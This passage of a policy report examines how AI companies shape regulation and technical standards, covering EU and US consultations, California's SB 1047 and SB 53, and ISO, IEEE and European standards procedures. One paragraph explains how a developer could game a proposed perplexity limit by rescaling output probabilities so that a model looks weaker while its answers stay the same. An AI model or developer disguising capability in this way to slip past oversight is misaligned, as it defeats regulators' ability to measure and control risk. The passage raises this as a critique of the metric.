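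Invitations to smaller consultations were even more lopsided. Before proposing its Digital Omnibus, a package that loosens the AI Act and data protection law, the Commission held five "reality check" workshops. LobbyControl counts 114 companies and 9 civil society organisations among the 138 attendees. Soares reports that organisers of one such event asked attendees which provisions were "unnecessarily burdensome and costly for industry". The question let attendees complain about costs but not say which protections were worth the expense.

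An open call in the United States produced the opposite mix. When the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, it received 10,068 submissions. In the Harvard working paper *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to sort the submissions and corrected some of the results by hand. They discarded 485 as unserious, off-topic or vague. Of the remaining 9,583, they attributed 16 to "Big Tech", 249 to "Small Tech" and 9,318, or 97 percent, to "civil society".

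The "civil society" label includes private individuals, every trade association and large companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo, so a submission from the US Chamber of Commerce counts as civil society. The sixteen Big Tech submissions make up less than 0.2 percent of the total, but that figure does not measure the companies' influence over the plan. The paper was published before the plan, so it covers what people asked for but not whose requests succeeded.

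### Why access is not proof of influence

To show influence, a researcher needs to know what a company wanted and what officials would have done without it, and can't learn either from meeting counts. Dagens PS's *Google fick 302 möten i Bryssel*, citing a Financial Times count, reports that two environmental groups have had the most meetings in Brussels since the 2024 European election. WWF had 431 and Transport & Environment had 410, compared with Google's 302, yet the two groups largely failed to stop the EU from weakening its green rules. They had mostly met Green and left-wing members of the European Parliament, who are in the minority, while the American companies met members across the spectrum.

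Comparing texts gives better evidence of influence than counting meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the Digital Omnibus with the companies' lobbying positions article by article and finds close parallels. These parallels could have other causes, though. In September 2024, Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness had already singled out the AI Act and data protection for reform. The industry also did not get everything it wanted. Negotiators settled the AI part of the package in May 2026. CCIA Europe (2026), the technology trade association's European arm, welcomed the delay to the rules on high-risk systems but complained that the negotiators had kept a registration duty the Commission had wanted to drop.

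American rulemaking offers a more exact test of one channel, the supply of evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, and comments from civil society 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. We would not expect these results if companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material.

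This is evidence against the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone, but it doesn't rule out capture through other channels. A citation count misses unpublished data, which developers have and universities lack. The study also sorted commenters by affiliation without tracing who had paid for the research they cited. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual firms did, so some of industry's evidence is submitted by trade associations rather than by the firms themselves.

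The research that Tran and colleagues review is divided on whether comments change rules. Some studies find that well-resourced businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Another study, of 854 federal rules, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite a comment to reject it in a way that will hold up in court.

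### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Companies' requests can be traced through two California bills by state senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047, which he introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more. Developers would have needed to be able to shut a model down and, under later drafts, to have a yearly outside audit. The first version would also have created a state regulator, the Frontier Model Division.

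In July 2024, Anthropic wrote to the legislature offering to support the bill if it was amended. The company asked for the new regulator to be removed and for much tighter limits on the state's power to punish developers before any harm had occurred. The August amendments removed the regulator and largely confined penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. Wiener publicly said he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals. His statement and the close match between the requests and the amendments are unusually strong evidence of the company's influence.

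Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, and OpenAI argued that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected in his veto message that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

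Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. He had objected in his veto message that SB 1047 focused only on the largest models, but SB 53 also singles out the largest models and companies, so that objection can't explain the difference between the two bills. SB 53 dropped the duty to take reasonable care, the shutdown requirement and the audit. A July 2025 draft would have required audits from 2030, but the final text left them out. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025.

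The outcome suited the companies, but there are possible explanations other than lobbying. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended starting with transparency. By then the leading developers had already published safety frameworks, so a law requiring them added little burden and met less resistance. People outside the industry had also opposed SB 1047, including Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress.

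These explanations are hard to separate from industry influence. One of the advisory group's three leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047 and ran a start-up that Andreessen Horowitz had funded. Yet the group also argued for outside evaluation, which the law does not require. Companies probably narrowed the range of bills that could pass, and the advisers and the governor chose within that range. The evidence for this is circumstantial, unlike the evidence of industry influence on the August 2024 amendments.

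### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise them over time. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web, they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the first token that actually appeared, p₂ to the second and so on, then for a text of N tokens:

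perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives each correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that predicts perfectly has a perplexity of 1. Because lower perplexity means better prediction, a limit on capability would set a minimum score. For example, a rule could bar any developer from going below 5 on an agreed text without proving that its safeguards work.

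Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. It can become far better at writing software or planning an attack while its prediction of ordinary text hardly improves. A perplexity floor would therefore limit only one way of making AI more capable.

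A developer can game a perplexity measure without changing a model's answers. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1. If the developer takes the square root of both and rescales them to add up to 1, they become 0.75 and 0.25. Perplexity on that token rises from 1.11 to 1.33, so the model looks weaker, but it still ranks the same token first and gives the same answer if it always picks its first choice.

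Human performance is also not a useful reference point on this scale. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that people did worse at this task than even a small model of the time. AI exceeded human ability by this measure years ago, so a limit has to be based on something else. A floor on perplexity is meant to limit the general pace of progress, whereas the biological-weapons test described earlier is meant to detect a particular danger, and a model could pass either one and fail the other.

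Any metric would restrict some developers sooner than others, and the developers themselves hold most of the data that would show which ones. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore each have a commercial stake in which metric is chosen, though this doesn't make either company's technical argument wrong.

### The case for listening, and its limits

Kaplan's reply also illustrates why officials consult firms. Few people outside a frontier developer could have tested the proposal against unpublished figures within four days. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency officials, which found that they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations.

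Rivalry between AI companies gives officials some protection against being misled, because they can use one company's expertise to check another's where they disagree. In their submissions on the AI Action Plan, Anthropic called for mandatory testing where models pose serious national security risks, while IBM preferred voluntary assessments. Anthropic also wanted export restrictions on some model weights (the numerical values that a trained model runs on), while Meta said that such controls on open models would weaken the United States.

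The protection fails when companies want the same thing. Carvão and colleagues found that large technology companies and venture capital firms, despite their differences, converged on federal pre-emption, a national law that overrides state laws. No competitor had a reason to point out how that would harm the public. The case for letting states experiment came from groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation with no frontier model and no inside data to offer in exchange for a meeting.

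## How standards committees divide the work

International standards committees follow a written procedure that gives each participant a role. The main committee for AI is SC 42, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run through JTC 1, their joint committee on information technology. ISO lists the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation, as the committee's secretariat. The members of SC 42 are national standards bodies, some private and some public, with one vote per country. Company employees can write the text of standards, although companies themselves cannot be members.

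ISO (2026) announced in May that a single edition of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1, would replace the separate rules of ISO, IEC and JTC 1 from 5 October. Every project must now be assigned to a working group with named experts. ISO and IEC will cancel any project that does not reach its final approval stage within 36 months, although an international standard may get one extension of up to a year.

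### From proposal to publication

Under the Directives that ISO/IEC (2026) published in July, a frontier developer cannot itself propose an international standard that fixes the score, baseline and margin for the biological-weapons test described earlier. Proposals must come from national bodies, committees or their secretariats, the leadership of ISO or IEC, or organisations with "category A" liaison status. Category A is open to non-profit membership organisations with a broad international reach, so a global trade association could qualify if two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it. The developer would need to persuade such an association or a national body to propose the standard.

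ISO and IEC rely on their members to set the agenda. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) explains that they respond to market need, as shown by their members' proposals. A dangerous capability will therefore have no standard unless an eligible proposer takes it up.

The proposer gains an early advantage by nominating the project leader and supplying a first draft or at least an outline. National bodies then normally have twelve weeks to vote on whether to start the project, which needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote. In a committee with 17 or more participating members, at least five of the supporters must also nominate experts.

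Company staff participate most directly in the working group that writes the draft. National bodies appoint the group's experts, who act in a personal capacity. An OpenAI engineer appointed by the American body could argue for wording that the body later votes against. Convenors, who chair working groups, and project leaders must set aside any national position. The clauses on these roles do not mention an employer's position, although under ISO's separate code of conduct, participants are asked to put the benefit of the international community first.

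Once the experts agree on a working draft, the committee circulates it to its members for at least eight weeks. Observing members, which have no duty to vote, may also comment, and the committee must respond to every comment. The chair then judges whether there is consensus, which the Directives define as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity, and objectors have a right to be heard but no veto. The chair and the committee's other leaders decide which interests count as "concerned", which gives them considerable discretion over a subject that affects almost everyone.

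| Stage | Who acts | What company staff may do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start | Help a national body or trade association prepare the proposal |
| Working draft | Experts in a working group write the text | Draft, edit and lead the group |
| Committee draft | National bodies and liaison organisations comment, and the chair judges consensus | Suggest comments at home and help the working group answer them |
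| Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote over 12 weeks | Advise a national body, without a vote of their own |
| Final draft | All national bodies vote over six weeks | The same |

A draft that passes the enquiry vote with no technical changes goes straight to publication. Otherwise it may go to a final vote, after which nobody can make technical changes.

### Seventeen votes to seven

A draft must meet two conditions to pass either the enquiry vote or the final vote. At least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against. The conditions can cover different sets of votes, because national bodies that have not joined the committee may vote at these stages too. If Y and N are the votes for and against, P marks participating members and O marks all other national bodies, the draft passes when:

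Y_P / (Y_P + N_P) ≥ 2/3, and

(N_P + N_O) / (Y_P + N_P + Y_O + N_O) ≤ 1/4

If 24 participating members vote on the biological-weapons test, 17 for and 7 against, and nobody else votes, the draft fails. Its 70.8 percent support exceeds the required two-thirds, but the 29.2 percent against exceeds the one-quarter limit. When only participating members vote, a draft therefore needs at least three-quarters support, and the two-thirds condition makes no difference. A vote of 18 to 6 would have passed.

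Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes that arrive without technical comments. Small changes in who votes, and how, can therefore reverse the result:

| Votes cast | In favour, participating members | Against, all votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members split 17–7 | 70.8% | 29.2% | Fails |
| The same, but two of the seven give no technical comments | 77.3% | 22.7% | Passes |
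| Participating members split 17–7, and four other countries vote yes | 70.8% | 25.0% | Passes |
| Participating members split 20–4, and three other countries vote no | 83.3% | 25.9% | Fails |

Because comments must be technical, a country that objects to a safety standard on the basis of values must state its objection in technical terms to be sure its vote counts. For example, a country that believes the proposed margin exposes the public to too much danger could propose a lower margin and give reasons. If the country and the committee's leaders disagree about whether a comment is technical, the technical management board of ISO or IEC takes up the dispute.

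If a draft fails a vote, the chair may send a revised version to another vote, return it to the committee for comments or turn it into a Technical Specification, which has a lower status than an international standard. The committee may also cancel the project.

Companies do not vote at any stage of this process, but their staff can sit on the domestic "mirror committees" through which national bodies usually form their positions. Under the Directives, national bodies must take account of all relevant interests but can choose how to do so. A multinational can therefore ask to be heard in every country where it has an office, while a local charity has only one national committee to approach.

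### What ISO/IEC 42001 leaves to the firm

ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's best-known standard, shows how the committee has handled acceptable risk so far. Published in December 2023, it sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI work. It applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, whether a frontier laboratory or a regional hospital.

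An organisation that follows the standard must write an AI policy, set objectives and assess its risks. It must also consider how its systems could affect individuals and society, treat the risks it finds, audit itself and correct failures. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, documentation and the reporting of concerns. The organisation compares its plans with that list and may leave out a control if it records a justification.

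ISO/IEC 42001 leaves many decisions to the firm. It requires the firm to have criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, but the firm writes those criteria. Two developers could both conform even if one barred models that raised a novice's chance of making a biological weapon more than 1.5-fold and the other set the limit at threefold. An auditor would check that each developer had a limit, applied it and reviewed it. The standard resembles the management-based regulation that Clark and Hadfield describe, except that no law compels a firm to adopt it.

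The standard is still useful. A company without an inventory of its systems or a named person responsible for them is unlikely to manage a serious danger well, and outside certification makes neglect harder to hide. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification. From this, customers can learn that the company has a functioning process, but not how dangerous its latest model is.

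Standards of this kind are also easier to agree on, because a hundred organisations with different views of risk can all accept a duty to assess it. Fort's comparison of three possible groups of countries suggests that a shared threshold would be much harder to agree on. She assigned safety thresholds for frontier models to a small group of like-minded governments, because such standards reflect their values and appetite for risk. For a group as broad as SC 42's membership, she suggested subjects that benefit from wide participation, such as shared methods for interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). She rated the broad group high on legitimacy but low on speed and expertise.

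In 2024, Fort also found that standards bodies had concentrated on terminology and general AI matters and had done less work on measurement and performance testing. Their work has progressed since then, but this order makes sense because a committee can define "risk" before anyone knows how to measure it.

### Shorter routes through IEEE and Appia

Companies that find SC 42 too slow can take their work to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that develops standards through groups of individuals or organisations instead of national delegations. In an organisation-based project, a company can be a member and cast its own vote, which ISO never allows. To be approved, a standard needs ballots from at least 75 percent of the ballot group and yes votes from at least 75 percent of those voting for or against. A 17–7 vote would therefore fail at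 the IEEE too.

IEEE 7000-2021, one of IEEE's AI-related standards, sets out a process for finding and addressing ethical concerns while engineers design a system. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it governs how an organisation works and lets users decide how to weigh values. Fort does not consider IEEE truly international, because a disproportionate share of its participants come from the United States. Engineers from other countries can join without going through a national body, but their countries have no national vote to offset the number of American participants.

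The Appia Foundation aims to do a later part of the work, turning general standards into criteria that an assessor can check. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, launched it on 17 June 2026. One layer of its specifications will cover what an organisation must do, and another will cover how to evaluate whether it has done it. Its 13 initial members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, industrial companies such as Siemens and Ericsson, testing firms and an insurer. Anthropic and Meta were not among them.

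Appia's main practical idea is to reuse evidence. *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, gives the example of a recruitment tool. One company builds the language model, another adapts it to judge candidates, a contractor connects it to the employer's systems, and the personnel department configures it. Under Appia's plan, each party would demonstrate conformity only for the part it controls, and the others could rely on that evidence. A small employer would not have to test a model it cannot inspect, but any weakness in the first test would affect everyone further down the chain.

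Writing the criteria gives Appia's members considerable influence. ISO/IEC 42001 may require a firm to test its model, but an assessor still needs to know which test to run, how hard to try and what counts as a pass. As in the biological-weapons trial, those choices can decide the result. The Appia Foundation says its members write the specifications in working groups that any of them can join, and it invites companies to join early for "the chance to influence the criteria while they are still taking form". Clubic objects that the founders are writing rules that they themselves will have to follow.

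Some features of the project limit that influence. The specifications will be free to read, whereas Fort notes that most ISO and IEC standards are behind a paywall. The foundation accepts that meeting its criteria does not amount to complying with the law. It also plans an advisory board for academics, governments and civil society, though advising gives them less influence than a place in the drafting group would. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents third-party checking as part of the project's purpose, which could make a firm's own claims less important. But the testing companies have an interest of their own. Nemko Digital (2026), a founding member that sells assessments of AI systems, says it is helping to shape the framework.

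Appia's specifications could later become international standards. The foundation's host, the Joint Development Foundation, has already taken outside specifications through JTC 1, including OpenChain, which covers the management of open-source licences and became ISO/IEC 5230 in 2020. The 2026 Directives replace the route OpenChain used with a new adoption process. National bodies would still vote, but Appia's members would have finished the text before the committee saw it.

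### Why Washington relies on private standards

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs US federal agencies to use technical standards from private voluntary consensus bodies instead of writing their own. Agencies may make an exception when using such a standard would be unlawful or impractical, but they must explain why. The Office of Management and Budget gives detailed instructions in Circular A-119, which it revised in 1998 and 2016. The policy saves agencies money and spares companies from having to meet separate specifications for government and other customers.

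The circular requires a voluntary consensus body to have openness, balance, due process, an appeals procedure and consensus. Balance means that no single interest dominates the decisions. Appia's initial members include developers, industrial users, assessors and an insurer, but no consumer organisation or university, so an agency would have reason to ask whether it met the balance requirement.

Under the circular, agencies also keep the authority to decide the level of acceptable risk and the level of protection, and they use private standards for matters such as test methods. For the biological-weapons rule, an agency would choose the limit and a standards body would design the trial. But if the agency adopted the trial without examining its score and margin, it could leave the standards body to make the decision that the circular reserves for the agency. This division also assumes that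 an agency has legal authority to set a limit, but no American agency yet has a general power to do so for frontier models.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, supports this system without controlling it. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. Fort reports that NIST's 2024 plan for AI standards listed terminology, testing practices and incident response among the subjects ready for standards, and methods for explaining a model's behaviour among those that needed more scientific work first.

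The US AI Safety Institute, housed at NIST, was small for this work. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists about a dozen staff, $10 million in funding and no regulatory powers. It also reports criticism that such institutes might duplicate standards bodies and that close ties to industry might affect their impartiality. In June 2025 the Commerce Department reorganised the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also tests models.

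NIST has taken on more of the drafting since 2025, when it began a pilot project to write "zero drafts", preliminary texts prepared after collecting public suggestions. The first subjects included documentation for datasets and models, and methods for testing AI systems. NIST then offers the text to a private standards body, which can change or reject it. To reach SC 42, a zero draft would still need an eligible proposer, such as the American national body.

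Zero drafts move some of the early advantage from companies to a public agency. People who could never spend three years on a committee can comment on a draft before the committee receives it, and if the draft is good, the committee may keep much of it. These commenters have less say after that, because companies with staff in the working group can reopen any part of it for debate.

In early 2026, CAISI asked the public for information on how to secure AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It then launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards and open protocols, along with research on agents' security and how to establish an agent's identity. CAISI brings companies together and supplies research, while private bodies adopt the standards.

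### Who takes part and who prevails

The formal rules do not show who gets the standard they want. The best-known evidence comes from the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, who surveyed American and European businesses about international product standards. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), they reject the view that experts simply find the best technical answer. A standard creates winners and losers, because firms whose products already match it pay little, while the others must redesign theirs.

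Büthe and Mattli found that to influence international standards, firms needed early notice of proposals and effective representation abroad, as well as money and technical skill. European countries typically had one recognised standards body at the top of an orderly national system, which passed information to firms and presented a single national position abroad. The United States had many competing standards organisations, loosely coordinated by ANSI. European firms therefore tended to do better in ISO and IEC than American firms, despite the size of the American economy.

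Those surveys predate SC 42 and rely on firms' own reports of their influence. Their result may also transfer poorly to AI, because American companies build many of the leading models and ANSI runs the committee's secretariat, so American firms should have little trouble learning about proposals. The more durable lesson is that an organisation's influence depends on whether it gets involved while the draft can still change. Büthe and Mattli surveyed businesses, so their results do not cover how consumer groups or universities fared against firms.

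In December 2020, ISO counted 31 participating and 16 observing members in SC 42, with six published standards and 22 under development. These public figures count countries and documents, so they do not measure corporate influence. A study of that influence would need the number of experts from each country, their employers and the changes they obtained in the standards.

The rules allow open participation, but taking part takes a lot of staff time. An expert who gives one day a week to a project for the full 36 months spends about 150 working days on it. That would be a negligible share of a frontier developer's staff time, but 4 percent of the staff time of a charity with five employees, all for a single document. Attending in person also requires travel. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2026) lists recent plenary meetings in Berlin, Vienna, Seoul, Versailles and Delhi.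 Remote attendance reduces travel costs, but the chair, committee manager, convenors and editors keep the work going between meetings, and those jobs go to people whose employers can spare them.

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) accept that industry can capture private standards, but still prefer them to traditional regulation. They compare standards with the regulation governments can realistically produce, which may be slow, poorly informed and limited to one country. They argue that better-designed procedures and government support can reduce the danger of capture. Their case is weaker for risk thresholds than for reporting formats, because they concede that technical experts' interests often diverge from the public's.

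Consensus procedures limit a single company's influence. For a developer to get its preferred text through SC 42, experts from several countries must accept it, every comment must be answered, and in a ballot of 24 countries at least 18 must vote for it. The developer's rivals can also send experts, who would probably notice if it proposed a test that only its own model could pass.

The same procedures do less to restrain an industry whose members agree. The Directives let a committee cap the number of experts each country appoints to a working group, but the rules on working groups don't cap the number who come from companies. If most of the experts work for developers that want to choose their own risk limits, the draft can leave those limits out without any single firm forcing the decision. A consumer group that wanted a limit would need more than a quarter of the voting countries to oppose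 the draft in order to block it, and there would then be no international standard.

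## How the European Union turns legal goals into technical rules

International standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 have no legal force, but the European Union can give a private standard some legal force. Since 1985, EU product laws have stated "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards bodies. The AI Act of 2024 follows this model for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the EU appointed independent experts to write a code of practice. Companies took part in both processes, but their employees drafted the text of the standards and not the code.

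### From a legal requirement to a presumption of conformity

High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices and lifts. The company that puts such a system on the market (the "provider" in the Act) must manage its risks, use suitable data, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. These duties are broad. Article 9, for instance, requires the provider to reduce risks until the remaining risk is acceptable, but does not define how much risk is acceptable.

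The European Commission asks the standards bodies to fill in the detail through a standardisation request. It sent CEN and CENELEC the first request on AI in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and replaced it in 2025 with one that matched the final text. The two bodies had already set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its experts write the drafts, and the national standards bodies then put each draft to a public enquiry. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), anyone in a member country can comment, even without belonging to the national body. The national bodies also vote, but since a 2022 reform, only those from the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area decide whether to adopt a standard that the Commission has requested.

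The Commission then assesses the finished text and, if it approves, cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Citation creates a presumption of conformity: authorities must presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. A standard written for this purpose is called a harmonised standard.

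| Step | Who decides | What companies can do |
|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | European Parliament and member governments | Lobby |
| Standardisation request | Commission | Comment beforehand |
| Draft standard | Experts in JTC 21 | Supply experts, who write and edit the text |
| Enquiry and vote | National standards bodies | Comment, and argue their case in national committees |
| Assessment and citation | Commission | No formal part |

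In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission says that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and that they explain the law to the experts but don't draft the standards. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that fails to meet the Act's requirements, but it says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets them.

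If the Commission refuses a bad standard, Article 41 of the Act lets it fill the gap by writing "common specifications" itself, which carry the same presumption of conformity. It may also write them if, for example, the standards bodies reject its request, miss its deadline or deliver a text that does too little to protect fundamental rights. In each case, the Commission may act only if no suitable standard is expected within a reasonable time. This power gives the Commission leverage over the committee, but the Commission has been reluctant to use it. In February 2026, with the drafts already late, it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications and might issue guidance instead. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

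### EN 18286, the first standard to complete the route

Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, which is a set of written policies and procedures for keeping their products within the law. The article lists 13 subjects the system must cover, including testing, data management, incident reporting and the division of responsibility among staff. The standard EN 18286:2026 turns this list into requirements and guidance. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard applies to organisations that provide AI systems in any sector.

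JTC 21 could have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose, and some companies wanted it to. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, draws on interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standards. It quotes an expert who sat on both the European and the international committee describing "a big push from the US, from Big Tech". The dispute over whether to adopt the standard delayed work on quality management by over a year. The experts eventually agreed to go through the international text line by line and change whatever did not fit the Act.

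The main difficulty was the meaning of "risk". In ISO/IEC 42001 it means risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a recruitment tool wrongly rejects a few hundred qualified applicants a year, a manager assessing organisational risk could weigh the likely cost of complaints against the tool's profits and decide to keep using it. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts even if none of them complains. The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 on these grounds.

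National bodies finished voting on the European text on 11 June 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records, and CEN-CENELEC had published it by the end of July. In October, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the Commission cited the standard through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its application from 14 October. Getting from the first request to a usable standard took about 41 months.

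A maker of recruitment software that follows EN 18286 can now expect an inspector to accept its quality management system. This presumption of conformity covers only Article 17 of the AI Act, not the separate duties on risk, data or accuracy. If the company had excellent testing procedures but still sold a tool that discriminates, following the standard would not be a defence.

Harmonised standards can also determine who checks a system. Providers of most of the high-risk systems that the Act lists by use, such as recruitment and credit tools, assess their own conformity. Providers of biometric systems may do so only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications, and must otherwise go to an outside body. Once JTC 21 completes the relevant standards, providers that apply them will therefore be able to self-assess some of the most intrusive systems on the list.

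### Who writes the drafts

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct tells participants not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added others whom colleagues had named in posts, and checked conference profiles. It found 143:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
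|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| All others | 29 | 20% |

The group's headline figure of 55 percent includes both companies and consultancies. More than half of the company representatives were European, and nearly a quarter came from US corporations, including four employees each from Microsoft and IBM.

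The list is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200 and the 143 were correctly classified, the true share for companies and consultancies could be between 39 percent (if none of the missing 57 belonged to either) and 68 percent (if all of them did). Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who advertises their membership, but consultants looking for clients probably have more reason to advertise it than civil servants do.

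A later survey appears to contradict Corporate Europe Observatory's count. JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness surveyed the members in March 2025, and the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Both results could be right, because Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultancies as corporate, while self-employed consultants may well have ticked "independent" in the survey. Without the consultancies, the corporate share in its count falls to 38 percent. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because the survey results are on a platform that requires a login. In January 2025 the Commission had acknowledged that industry still made up the majority.

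Headcounts are a weak guide to influence. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty of its members kept up with the work and at most five wrote standards. Another expert recalled hearing people from seven countries voice similar opinions in a meeting and later realising that they all had the same line manager. A multinational can send staff from its offices in several countries, and it can also hire consultants, who do not have to say publicly whom they represent.

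The national bodies that vote have a similar membership. Civil society made up 4 percent of the French committee and two of the 89 members of the British one, though the British body no longer votes on harmonised standards. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. Heads of delegation must present the position their national body agreed, which limits what their employers can gain, but they often have the time to shape that position first.

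Organisations outside the technology industry also hold some important posts. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, convenes the working group on quality management and risk management, and the trade unions lead the inclusiveness task group. At the time of the investigation, though, JTC 21's editor for quality management was a Microsoft employee who had also edited ISO/IEC 42001. Even with that advantage, the company's allies did not get the international standard adopted whole. Their opponents had a legal argument based on the Act's definition of risk, and the outcome suggests that such an argument can prevail against a better-resourced side.

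EU law gives four organisations, representing small firms, consumers, the environment and workers, the right to take part in setting standards, but they cannot vote. The EU pays part of their costs. The trade union confederation receives an average of €366,000 a year, and the consumer organisation €1.37 million, for work on all standards, from lifts to AI.

### Late standards and a later law

Providers were supposed to comply with most of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026, and the Commission wanted the standards at least a year earlier. JTC 21's task was difficult because the experts began before they knew the law's final wording, few of them had any precedent to follow, and each standard needed consensus among people who disagreed about its purpose. When a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the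 standards fitted together.

Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies were delaying on purpose to keep the work at the international level. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is consistent with this suspicion, but also with the companies sincerely preferring a standard they already used. Smaller firms had more to lose from the delay because companies without large legal departments depend most on guidance on how to comply.

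In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure to save time. They let a small group of active experts finish the six most delayed drafts before returning them to the working groups, and allowed publication after a successful enquiry without another vote. JTC 21 also put strict time limits on resolving comments. These measures favour participants who can respond quickly, so they may have made the process harder for charities and unions to follow.

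The legislators moved the deadline as well. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July, days before the original date:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed by use, such as recruitment, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

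The regulation's recitals cite late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities as reasons for the delay, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Commission originally proposed tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards, up to a final deadline. Parliament and the member governments chose fixed dates instead, so further delays in writing the standards will not automatically postpone the law.

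Delay has a lasting effect because a transitional rule generally exempts high-risk systems put on the market before the new date from the requirements, unless their design later changes significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore remain in use for years without meeting them. A committee that cannot amend the law has thus helped narrow the group of systems the law covers.

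### Fundamental rights in a technical committee

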